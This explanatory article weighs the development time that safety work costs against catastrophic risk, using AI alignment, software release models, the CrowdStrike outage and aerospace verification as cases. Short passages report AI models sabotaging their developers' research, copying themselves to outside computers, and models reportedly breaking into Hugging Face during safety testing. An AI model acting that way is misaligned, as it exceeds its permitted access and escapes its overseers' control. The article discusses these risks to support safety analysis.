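# How much development time is safety worth when a mistake could be catastrophic?

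## What is traded when a developer slows down for safety?

Engineers who build something dangerous spend part of their schedule making sure it will not hurt anyone. They fit protective parts, review one another's work, run tests, choose simpler designs that they can understand, and sometimes stop the whole project until somebody has explained a fault. The *development-time cost* of safety is the extra calendar time these practices add to a project, plus whatever people lose because of the delay. It is part of a wider *safety tax*, which includes all the extra time, money and computing power a safer system requires compared with a less safe one, and any performance it gives up.

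For most products, too little care can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a number of deaths, and whole industries are used to weighing such harms against the schedule. Designers of nuclear plants have had to consider larger harms. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the most extreme version of this tradeoff, since some researchers believe that a mistake could kill very many people or permanently end humanity's prospects. A delay that would be absurd for a photo-editing program may therefore be justified for advanced AI, though it may also be a waste if it removes no risk or itself leads to deaths.

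### Where the time goes

*Aligning adds time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists the ways safety takes up development time. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who has long argued that advanced AI endangers humanity, and he published the list on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Developers have to build extra components, such as a second AI that inspects the first. Some safety properties must hold throughout a system, so programmers have to attend to them in many small places. Changes need more approvals, and tests run longer and deeper, on single parts as well as on the whole. A less visible delay comes from refusing quick solutions. A programmer in a hurry can hand a task to an enormous neural network, but one who needs to see how the system reaches its results has to build something else, which takes longer.

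Yudkowsky argues that designers of a new system have to over-engineer every part because they cannot tell in advance which one will prove weak. On the Space Shuttle, it was a set of rubber seals called O-rings. From comparisons like this, he concludes that an aligned AI would take at least 50 per cent longer to build than a corner-cutting one, or two years longer, whichever is less. He bases this estimate on analogy, not measurement.

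Developers also spend time on paperwork such as a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A theatre that wants to reopen an old balcony might assemble one from an engineer's calculations, an inspection report and a limit on the number of seats.

More money and staff can recover some of this time, but not all of it. The classic account is Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing large software projects. Brooks observed that cost grows with the number of workers times the number of months, but progress does not. Cotton pickers can split a field among themselves, but programmers mostly can't split up the search for faults, because one repair often has to come before the test that exposes the next fault. Newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and the number of pairs who may have to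 talk to each other rises as n(n − 1)/2, from three pairs among three workers to 45 among ten. In one of his examples, three people have four months for a job and reach the first monthly milestone a month late. Their manager adds two more people. After a month spent training them and redividing the work, the product is just as late as if nobody had been added.

*Serial time* is the calendar time that a chain of dependent steps takes, no matter how many people work on it. Testing involves a lot of it. Brooks allotted half of a schedule to testing and a sixth to writing code. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most did. His evidence is a manager's experience from an early period of computing, and developers can now run many automated tests in parallel. But they still have to interpret a result before they fix the fault,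 and fix it before they test again. Testing also requires computing power, which costs money. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), soaring computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models.

### Building late and releasing late

A developer can take longer to build a product or wait to release one that already works. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes the time until a very advanced AI is technically ready from any deliberate pause before its release at scale. He expects decision-makers to have more control over the pause, because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine how long building takes.

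A pause before release prevents only the harms that release would cause. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them, which makes sense where the danger lies mainly in the customer's use. But an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out. (METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.) Thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and a system with unintended goals could sabotage its developers' research or copy itself to outside computers. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off the market, but somebody may steal it for as long as the company keeps it.

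In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that this happened during safety testing. More time spent on security before the test might have prevented the break-in, but a longer pause before release would not have.

### Errors that leave no second attempt

Most mistakes are recoverable. A cook who oversalts the soup can thin it, or at worst throw it away and use less salt tomorrow. An *unrecoverable error* leaves nobody able to correct it or apply its lesson. If a lone climber ties a knot wrongly and falls to her death, she can't try again, but other climbers can study the knot, so the error is still recoverable for climbing as a whole.

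Societies have mostly dealt with danger by observing what happens, limiting the damage, and then improving their safeguards. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), calls this the reactive approach and notes that it fails where there is "no opportunity to learn from failure". In those cases, precautions have to work the first time, and people can base them only on argument and partial tests.

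The size of a harm is separate from whether anyone can recover from it. Bostrom sorts harms by scope (how many people they reach) and by severity. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while a fatal car crash is personal and crushing. A recession in one country is wider in scope but endurable. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as a world war or the influenza pandemic of 1918. Some safety policies use a lower threshold. For example, a framework text on METR's website suggests thousands of deaths, or damage equivalent to billions of dollars.

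An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. It differs from a recoverable disaster in the way that losing one harvest differs from also eating the seed corn needed to plant the next. Philosophers have not settled the exact wording of the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and discusses, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or lost expected value.

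### Risks of waiting and risks of acting

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year, and Bostrom calculates that someone who kept that rate for life could expect about 1,400 more years. Even low rates add up over time. A hazard of 1 per cent a year gives about a 9.6 per cent chance of disaster over ten years.

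Risk that builds up like this for as long as a situation lasts is called *state risk*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step risk* comes from taking a step, such as launching a more capable system, and taking the step slowly does not in itself make it safer.

In Bostrom's example, a patient with severe heart disease faces both a state risk, the small chance of a fatal attack on every untreated day, and a step risk, the much larger danger of a few hours in surgery. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may become available. If the surgeon and the method will be the same next year, waiting adds a year of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. A developer who holds back an AI system is in a similar position. The delay lowers the step risk only if somebody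 uses the time to make the step safer, and meanwhile people stay exposed to whatever dangers a good system would have reduced.

### The break-even rule

A delay is worth its cost if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from catastrophe, exceeds the cost of the delay. With Δp for the reduction, L for the loss and C for the cost, the condition is

Δp × L > C.

Judge Learned Hand introduced a similar rule into American law in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury times the size of that injury. Hand also took the burden seriously, writing that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and that its keeper must go ashore at times. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so the rule for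 delays counts only how much the delay reduces the probability.

Suppose that a month's delay loses 1 unit of value and a catastrophe loses 1,000. The delay is then justified only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Safety work that reduces the risk from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent saves 2 units in expectation, which justifies the month. Work that reduces it only to 4.95 per cent saves half a unit, which does not. The calculation depends on the size of the reduction and not on the initial 5 per cent, so even a high risk does not justify a delay that fails to reduce it.

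The *break-even delay* is the longest delay whose cost does not exceed the value of the risk it removes. It is usually longer than the best delay. Suppose each month of delay still costs 1 unit, the first month of safety work removes 0.6 percentage points of risk, and each later month removes half as much as the month before. The first three months are worth 6, 3 and 1.5 units, each more than it costs. The fourth is worth only 0.75, so a developer who wants the greatest net gain stops after three. But the total benefit would exceed the total cost until the twelfth month, so the break-even delay is eleven months.

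People can also learn from work done during a delay. Bostrom distinguishes safety work that improves a system from tests that reveal how dangerous it already is. The *value of information* is how much a decision is expected to improve if people learn something before making it. A house buyer gains nothing from a survey if she will buy the house regardless of the results, and Bostrom says the value of safety tests likewise depends on whether decision-makers let the results affect the launch. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A developer that withholds a system today can still release it next year, but it may be unable to recall a released system once others have copied it.

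### Who pays for the delay, and who bears the loss

The developer and society would use different numbers in the rule. A company that is late keeps paying its staff, earns nothing yet from the product, and uses up its *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Part of that private cost is not a cost to society if customers buy an equally good and equally safe product from a competitor. Society also has losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. Brooks noticed this on a small scale when software was late and the computers or new facilities that depended on it went unused. He thought these secondary costs could outweigh all the others.

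The gap is wider for the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, 50 of them to the developer's owners and staff. A delay that does 1 unit of harm is then worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, but worthwhile for the developer only if it cuts the risk by at least 2 points, twenty times as much. A company reasoning correctly from its own interest will therefore skip many months of safety work that the world would want. Bostrom describes protection against existential risk as a global public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they paid for it. Even a large nation that produces it captures only a small part of the value, because most of the beneficiaries are foreigners or not yet born.

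The same distortion affects governments. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an actor weighs the danger of launching a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) system against the danger of going without its protection. A government that fears nuclear attack sees more danger to itself in going without the system than humanity as a whole faces, so it will accept a riskier launch than is best for humanity. Binder concludes that a safety technique that becomes public may raise the total risk if it makes the system just safe enough for a selfish actor to launch but still too dangerous for everyone else.

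### Three disputed quantities

People who agree on the rule and apply it from society's point of view still favor very different delays. They disagree about how large the loss from a catastrophe would be, how much society would lose by waiting, and how much risk a month of safety work removes.

Policymakers price small reductions in individuals' risk of death using the *value of a statistical life*, a sum of money per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay 50 dollars to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent one expected death. This method does not give a price for extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates 10^16 potential future lives on Earth alone, assuming the planet can support a billion people for another billion years. An older argument of his, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk*, holds that reducing existential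 risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years from a utilitarian point of view. The same reasoning justifies a far shorter delay if it counts only people now alive.

The harm from delay is just as uncertain. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's 2026 paper counts those deaths as a reason not to wait, because superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could cure disease and ageing. But a day's delay would lose that many lives only if the system could save all of them from its first day. For a system that writes advertisements, a month's delay mainly costs some revenue.

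Nobody can yet measure the third quantity directly. A month of safety work may remove a known fault, or it may only confirm that researchers do not understand the system. The estimates themselves add risk, because a calculation that gives a tiny probability of disaster may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often larger than the calculated probability. Suppose a team calculates a risk of one in a million. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is one in a hundred, the total risk is about one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Another month checking the analysis might then be worth more than another month working on the system.

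## How does ordinary software development decide when to stop testing, and where does that reasoning fail?

Most software teams stop testing long before they have found every fault. They release a version that seems good enough, watch how it behaves, and fix what goes wrong. If a new version fails badly, they *roll back*, or restore the previous version, and later release a correction, called a *patch*. An online retailer whose site shows the wrong shoe sizes for an hour can apologise and refund its customers. When failures do this little harm, another month of testing is usually not worth it.

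Engineers have turned this habit into explicit rules. An *error budget* limits how much a running service may fail before its developers have to stop changing it. A release-time model calculates how long to test a new program before release. Both compare the time and effort that more care takes with the failures it would prevent, as the break-even rule does. They rely on assumptions that hold for a shopping site but not for a system where an error could be unrecoverable.

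### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a book on how Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running, tabulates how much downtime each level of *availability* allows. Availability is the share of the time that a service works. A service with 90 per cent availability can be down for 36.5 days a year. In a 30-day month, 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and 99.99 per cent allows about four. Google usually counts requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims for 99.99 per cent availability can fail 250 of them.

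The error budget is this permitted amount of failure. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, product managers set a reliability target for each quarter, and a monitoring system measures what the service achieves. Developers may release new versions while some budget remains. If the target is for 99.999 per cent of requests to succeed and one fault makes 0.0002 per cent of the quarter's requests fail, that fault uses a fifth of the budget. Once the budget runs out, releases stop for a while and the engineers put more work into testing and reliability.

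Google largely judges its developers on how quickly they release new features, and its reliability engineers on how steadily the service runs, so the two groups tend to disagree about how much testing is enough. The error budget settles this disagreement by giving developers their own reason to test more when the budget is nearly gone, because another failure would block their next launch. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

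Google does not aim for perfect reliability because each improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and customers soon stop noticing. Somebody whose phone works 99 per cent of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99 or 99.999 per cent of the time. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth 0.09 per cent of that revenue, or $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more. Google also treats its reliability target as a maximum, because a team that far exceeds it has spent time that could have gone into new features.

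The $900 is the revenue the service's owner would otherwise lose. It leaves out the harm to the customer, which may be far greater if the customer was trying to call an ambulance. Google's engineers do make exceptions for worse kinds of failure. In a contacts app, they would repair missing profile pictures while the service kept running, but they would consider shutting it down if it showed one user's private contacts to another. Google's *Introduction* to the same book says 100 per cent is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but it exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

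### Staged release and the case for real use

Teams can limit the harm from a failure by releasing a new version to a few users first. Engineers call this a *canary release*, after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame a canary sooner than a person. The team compares those few users with everyone else and extends the release if it sees no difference.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives. If it handles all the traffic, a service with a budget of 43 minutes of complete failure would exhaust that budget in 3.6 hours. If it is first released as a canary, handling only 5 per cent of the traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail and the budget lasts three days, which gives the engineers much longer to notice the fault.

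Staging takes time too. A canary that ends after a handful of requests reveals little, and one that runs at night can miss faults that appear only under heavy load. But a team that releases every day and runs one canary at a time can't watch each one for a week. It has to release less often or accept a weaker test.

The best argument for these norms is that real use exposes faults that no test does. Customers have old computers, odd combinations of settings and habits that nobody on the team imagined. Google's engineers accept that their test environments never quite match the real service and that some faults will reach users whatever they do. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, a traffic navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that many faults get past the tests.

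Frequent small releases also make bad changes easier to undo and get fixes to users sooner. Google attributes about 70 per cent of its outages to changes in a running system, so a team could have fewer outages for a while by changing nothing, but it would also be holding back security patches. For a product whose failures are small, a month of careful use by a few customers may improve safety more than another month of laboratory testing.

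### The Goel-Okumoto release rule

A team that has not yet released anything has no record of failures in use, so an error budget can't tell it when to launch. Around 1980, the researchers Goel and Okumoto proposed a formula for this decision, which Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate. Its starting point is that testing finds faults quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Children hunting for Easter eggs have the same experience, because the fewer eggs remain, the longer it takes to come across one. The expected number of faults found by time t is

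m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number of faults that people would eventually find and b is the rate at which testing finds each one. At time t, testers are therefore finding faults at a rate of ab e^(−bt).

Let c1 be the cost of fixing a fault before release, c2 the cost of a fault after release, and c3 the cost of a week of testing, including any cost of being late. Another week of testing costs c3, and each fault found in that week saves c2 − c1. Testing should stop when the savings no longer cover the week, which happens at the time T when

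ab e^(−bT) = c3/(c2 − c1).

Solving for T gives

T = (1/b) × ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

Suppose a program has 100 faults and b is 0.05 a week, so testers begin by finding about five faults a week. A fault costs $1,000 to fix before release and $10,000 after it, and testing costs $5,000 a week. The team should stop when it finds fewer than 0.56 faults a week, which happens after about 44 weeks, with about 11 faults left. If users eventually run into all 11, the total cost of testing and faults is about $420,000. The total would be $1 million with no testing and about $625,000 with two years of testing. The team deliberately leaves the 11 faults in because finding and fixing them before release would cost more than fixing them afterward.

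If each week of delay also loses $20,000 in sales, the release date moves earlier, to week 12, with about 56 faults left. If testing and lateness together cost $45,000 a week or more, the formula's best option is to release the program without testing.

Suppose that a fault after release costs a thousand times as much, $10 million. The optimal testing time rises only to about 184 weeks, with an expected 0.01 faults left. It grows with the logarithm of the cost of a fault, because every 46 weeks of testing removes 90 per cent of the remaining faults. Each tenfold increase in that cost therefore adds another 46 weeks.

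In the extreme case, where every fault would kill all 8 billion people alive and each death is valued at $5 million, the formula gives about 626 weeks of testing, or twelve years. That is surprisingly short, and the figure is unreliable because it assumes that testers keep finding 90 per cent of the remaining faults every 46 weeks until the expected number left is a few trillionths of one fault.

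The formula can also imply that a program should never be released because its failures would cost too much. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that testing time cannot exceed the useful life of the software. If a program will be obsolete after three years, or 156 weeks, and needs 184 weeks of testing, its owner should not use it at all.

### An update that rollback could not undo

An ordinary software fault in July 2024 exposed the weak points of these norms. CrowdStrike's Falcon program protects computers against attackers, and part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. But it sent small data files describing new methods of attack to all customers at once. The company had a safety reason to hurry, since customers stay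 exposed to a new attack until the file arrives.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed that one kind of data file had 21 fields while the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In every test, and in every file the company had sent out before, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look for a 21st value. On 19 July, a new file required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

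According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had trusted the new file partly because a test in March and four earlier deployments had succeeded. Neither the test nor the deployments had exercised the 21st field, so their success was not evidence about it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which is quick by ordinary standards. This protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that administrators had to fix each machine by hand unless they could automate the work. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Hospitals rescheduled non-urgent procedures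 and some emergency telephone systems went down, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

The missing precautions would have taken little time. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check on the number of fields, and six days later they added a second check that stops the program from reading past the end of its data. The right check is easier to write once you know what went wrong, but a staged release would not have required anyone to guess the fault. The affected computers crashed soon after receiving the file, so a trial on a small number of them would probably have exposed the problem and delayed the release only briefly. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files.

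### Assumptions that move the release date

Some assumptions behind the ordinary methods can fail without much harm, because a team can correct for the error by changing the numbers. One is *perfect repair*, the assumption that programmers remove every fault instantly and without introducing another. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists it among the assumptions of the Goel-Okumoto model. If one repair in five creates a new fault, the release date in the example moves from 44 weeks to about 55.

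Contracts can also require a developer to compensate customers for failures. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* gives customers a 10 per cent credit if monthly uptime falls below 99.9 per cent, 25 per cent if it falls below 95, and 100 per cent if it falls below 90. These credits don't compensate a patient whose hospital postpones an operation because of an outage. A developer or regulator can account for outsiders' losses by adding them to c2. If each fault costs outsiders $90,000 on top of the developer's $10,000, the release date moves from 44 weeks to about 92.

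The cost formula also assumes that failures are numerous and that their costs add up. Eleven remaining faults cost eleven times as much as one, which makes sense for crashes but not for extinction, because humanity can die out only once. When even one failure is unacceptable, the relevant figure is the probability of having none in a given period. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives this probability as e raised to minus the number of failures expected in that period. In the example, a program released after 44 weeks has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of running for its first year without failure, and one released after 184 weeks has about a 99 per cent chance. A games company could accept the first figure, but if a failure would be an existential catastrophe, even the second leaves almost a 1 per cent risk in a single year.

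The formula works less well when the worst fault is also the hardest to find. It uses an average cost per fault and assumes that testing finds every fault at the same rate. If 99 faults cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million, which gives the release date of 184 weeks. But suppose testing is a hundred times slower to find the billion-dollar fault. After 184 weeks, the testers will almost certainly have found all the others and their progress will look excellent, but there is still a 91 per cent chance that the billion-dollar fault remains. More months of the same testing would hardly help. The developers would have to look for the fault in another way, or redesign the program so that no single fault can do so much damage.

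Tests that differ from real use cause the same problem. A team can adjust for customers using a program more heavily than testers do. But CrowdStrike's tests left out the one condition that triggered the fault, so repeating them would never have revealed it.

### Where the methods stop working

The assumptions that failures can be counted and survived are harder to do without. An error budget works because a service fails a little, its engineers learn something, and they start the next quarter with a fresh budget. Suppose a government allowed an AI developer a budget of one chance in 100,000 a year of causing human extinction. Nobody could monitor this budget by counting failures, because the count would be zero every year until the disaster, and nobody would be alive afterward to learn from it.

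The Goel-Okumoto formula has the same difficulty, because teams estimate a and b from the faults they have already found. They have nothing to count for a kind of failure that has never happened. They can count smaller faults and assume that the large one behaves similarly, but the testing data can't confirm that assumption.

Google's engineers have run into this problem with harms far smaller than a catastrophe. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), co-written by the founder of site reliability engineering (SRE) at Google, says that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that the company's products can now cause losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data. It calls these "error budgets of zero" and adds that learning from failures does not necessarily help prevent something that has never happened.

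Instead, engineers use a method developed by Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, which they can apply before anything has failed. They start with the losses they want to prevent, then work out how each control in the system could cause them, for example by acting at the wrong time or on false information.

One example is a Google outage in 2021. Google had an automatic system that reduced the computing capacity reserved for services that did not seem to need it. The system received a wrong figure for a critical service and planned to cut that service's allowance far below what it was using. It delayed each cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anybody. The delay removed no risk because nobody knew there was anything to check, and the service failed when the cut took effect.

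Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this kind of analysis takes weeks of engineers' work per system and has uncovered hundreds of ways in which Google's systems could fail. If so, it takes much less time than years of testing. But their evidence comes from the company's own experience, and they do not compare systems that were analyzed with similar systems that were not. Engineers can also miss dangers in this analysis, just as they can in a test.

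Staged release limits damage only if the harm stays within the group that receives the release. A faulty web page shown to 5 per cent of users harms at most those users, but an infectious virus released in 5 per cent of a city will not stay there, and neither will an AI system that can copy itself to outside computers. A small first release of such a system might still reveal minor faults, but it would not limit the damage from a major one. Rolling back also requires the developer to still control every copy.

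If nobody survives a mistake, nobody can be compensated, so the threat of lawsuits gives the developer no reason to be careful. Nobody will pay c2, so its value becomes a judgement about how much the future is worth, on which people differ enormously.

The formula's release date is less sensitive to that disagreement than to b, the rate at which testing finds faults. In the example with $10 million faults, making a fault cost a million times as much adds 276 weeks to the 184. Halving b from 0.05 a week to 0.025 moves the release date from 184 weeks to about 341. A fault would have to cost about 2,500 times as much to cause the same delay. A software company can estimate b from its test records. No such records exist for an error that has never occurred and must never occur, so any release date the formula gives rests on a guess about b.

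## How much longer does careful development take?

Past projects may show how much longer careful work takes than careless work, even if past failures can't supply a release date. In 2017, Yudkowsky made a specific claim about this in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which also contains his list of delays. He presented the claim as a proposition that readers could vote on.

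### Yudkowsky's proposition

The proposition compares a responsible project with a reckless one that has the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing power. The responsible project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 per cent chance of success, and it builds an advanced AI that does what people intend. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and builds a superintelligence that does not do what people intend. Yudkowsky estimates that in the ordinary case the responsible project takes at least 50 per cent or two years longer in serial time, whichever is less.

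If the reckless project takes T years, the responsible one therefore takes at least

T + min(0.5T, 2) years.

A one-year project becomes an 18-month project, and a ten-year project becomes a twelve-year one. The ten-year project takes only 20 per cent longer because the added time is capped at two years for any project over four years. The standard of safety in this claim is also modest, since the responsible project may still fail almost three times in four. A developer who wanted a 99 per cent chance of success would presumably need longer.

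Yudkowsky argues partly from other engineering. He names six demands, any one of which, as far as he knows, normally adds at least 50 per cent to development time:

- safety of any kind
- reliable behaviour in a new situation that nobody could test in advance
- reliable behaviour under strong forces
- avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
- resilience when strong optimization pushes a system into unusual behaviour
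- conformity to complicated wishes

His examples include space probes that nobody can correct after launch and OpenBSD, an operating system whose programmers kept it small to make it secure. He also mentions surgeons, who would work faster on large plants if they were allowed to kill 10 per cent of them.

His other reasons are specific to AI. A careful project would let the AI improve only small parts of itself, so programmers would have to do work that a reckless project leaves to the machine. The team would not run the AI on rented Amazon computers, because they would not trust Amazon with the code. People would have to approve the system's major actions, which would limit it to their speed. After a strange result, the team would stop and find the cause instead of trying patches until the system ran again. Yudkowsky also expects unpleasant surprises, because AI problems tend to be harder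 than they look, as happened with computer vision, which was once assigned to two undergraduates as a summer project.

He asks whether a project manager would believe that adding a deep, highly reliable feature could take only 10 per cent more time than leaving it out and cutting all the corners. Most would not, but this only suggests that the extra time exceeds 10 per cent and does not establish that it is 50 per cent.

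Records exist for several of his examples. Most are in money or *person-years*, where one person-year is one person's work for a year. Neither converts directly into calendar time, as Brooks observed, and only a few of the records include dates.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

Yudkowsky credits NASA with writing almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line. The best-known candidate for such code is the Space Shuttle's flight software. Fishman's 1996 magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* describes 260 people who maintained 420,000 lines of code on a budget of $35 million a year. The last 11 versions had a total of 17 errors. Fishman estimates that a commercial program of equal complexity would have had 5,000.

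About a third of the work came before anyone wrote any code. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, involved 6,366 lines of code and had a 2,500-page specification. Programmers and testers reported to different managers and competed to find errors. When somebody found one, the group corrected it, looked for similar errors elsewhere and changed whatever step had let it through.

In 1993 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, gave a much higher figure of about $100 million a year for the whole process of developing and checking the software. Neither figure is enough to confirm the ratio of 100 without the cost of an ordinary program that does the same job. Dividing the budget by the 420,000 lines would also overstate the cost of each line, because the staff maintained another 1.4 million lines for building and testing the flight software, according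 to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

According to the same study, six to nine months normally passed between the delivery of a new version to NASA and its first flight. NASA used that time both to test the software with the flight hardware and to train the crew, so safety checks account for only part of the wait.

Despite all this care, the software had errors that put crews' lives at risk (Orr, 2015). Orr cites a NASA estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance of a software error causing a disaster during ascent that the crew could not survive by ejecting. NASA also flew with known errors. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains that managers could grant a waiver for a known error if they judged the risk acceptable, and repair it later when they had time. So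 even this group sometimes decided that a repair was not worth a delay.

### The seL4 kernel

A *microkernel* is a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Beyond testing their microkernel, seL4's developers wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires.

Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that their team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 on its formal proof. The proof therefore multiplied the total effort by about ten, but nine of its person-years went into general tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years, or eight including the kernel itself.

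The eight person-years forecast for a second verified kernel is twice the four that a standard formula estimates for building seL4 by traditional methods, without a proof. It is only about a third more than the roughly six spent on Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel. These lower ratios depend on the forecast, since the team had not yet built the second kernel.

The project's dates bear more directly on Yudkowsky's proposition. The main project ran from April 2005 to July 2009. Klein and colleagues' charts suggest that the programmers had written the C code by about November 2007, and that most of the remaining 20 months went into the proof. The whole project therefore took about 65 per cent longer than the part that produced the code. Calendar time grew much less than effort because programmers and provers had worked side by side from the start. This rough comparison probably understates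 the delay, since a team with no proof to plan for might have written the code sooner.

The extra time uncovered many faults. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the seL4 team, reports 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 of them before the proof work on that code began in earnest, and the other 144 were found during it. But the proof does not cover everything. For example, an attacker might still learn secrets by timing the kernel's operations.

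Proof also makes later changes slower, by very different amounts:

- A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.
- A simple new function also took a day to write, and up to a week of further proof work.
- One change to a basic feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but needed about a person-year of new proof, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

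A team that expects to redesign its system every few months would pay these costs repeatedly.

But other proofs took less work once the first was finished. Klein and colleagues later proved that programs cannot alter data without permission. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they thought it would have taken from scratch.

### What each level of aircraft software adds

The aviation software standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B, requires more checks the worse the effect of a failure could be. The worst effect is minor at level D, major at C, hazardous at B and catastrophic at A, where catastrophic means something like the loss of the aircraft.

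Two estimates of what the levels cost differ widely. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman estimates that level D costs 15 per cent more than consumer or financial software of medium quality, and that level C costs 35 per cent more than level D, or about 55 per cent more in total. He thinks levels B and A add little more, because the extra reliability of level A has to come mainly from duplicate hardware, which his figures leave out. He also puts the overall increase in initial engineering cost at only 25 to 40 per cent. He sells advice on meeting the standard, so he has a reason to make it look affordable.

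*Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reports figures from a European study of flight-critical radio systems, made under the older standard. A programmer produces 25 to 64 lines a day at level D and 3 to 12 at level A, so each line at level A takes roughly five to eight times as much work. Some of the difference may arise because the most critical programs are harder to write, however much care is taken. Both sources measure effort or money, not calendar time.

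### Which checks are worth the time

Some of the time goes into work that does not improve safety. In the late 1990s, after manufacturers complained about delays, the US aviation regulator asked independent experts to find out how much. For *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) surveyed 300 people who worked with DO-178B. They asked how much time or money various practices took, and how much of each the respondents' companies would keep if the rules did not require it.

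| Practice | Called the time or cost substantial or worse | Would keep all or nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Having someone other than the author check the work | 48% | 59% |
| Tracing each requirement through code and tests | 55% | 66% |
| Quality assurance | about 32% | 73% |
| Testing each condition in a decision separately | about 75% | 24% |

The last practice applies only to level A. For example, if a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is running, testers must show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. Most respondents with level A experience said this test rarely or never found errors, but 21 people had found safety-critical errors while doing it. A company that dropped the test would save a lot of time but might miss a few safety-critical errors.

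Paperwork is harder to justify. More than half of the respondents had been told, at or near the end of a project, to update documents in ways that had no effect on safety or maintenance. In 61 per cent of those cases, the updates delayed approval. Getting approval from several countries adds more work. In *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*, Aviation Week reported that Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit equipment, was for the first time spending more on certification than on product development, partly because of hurdles to multinational approval.

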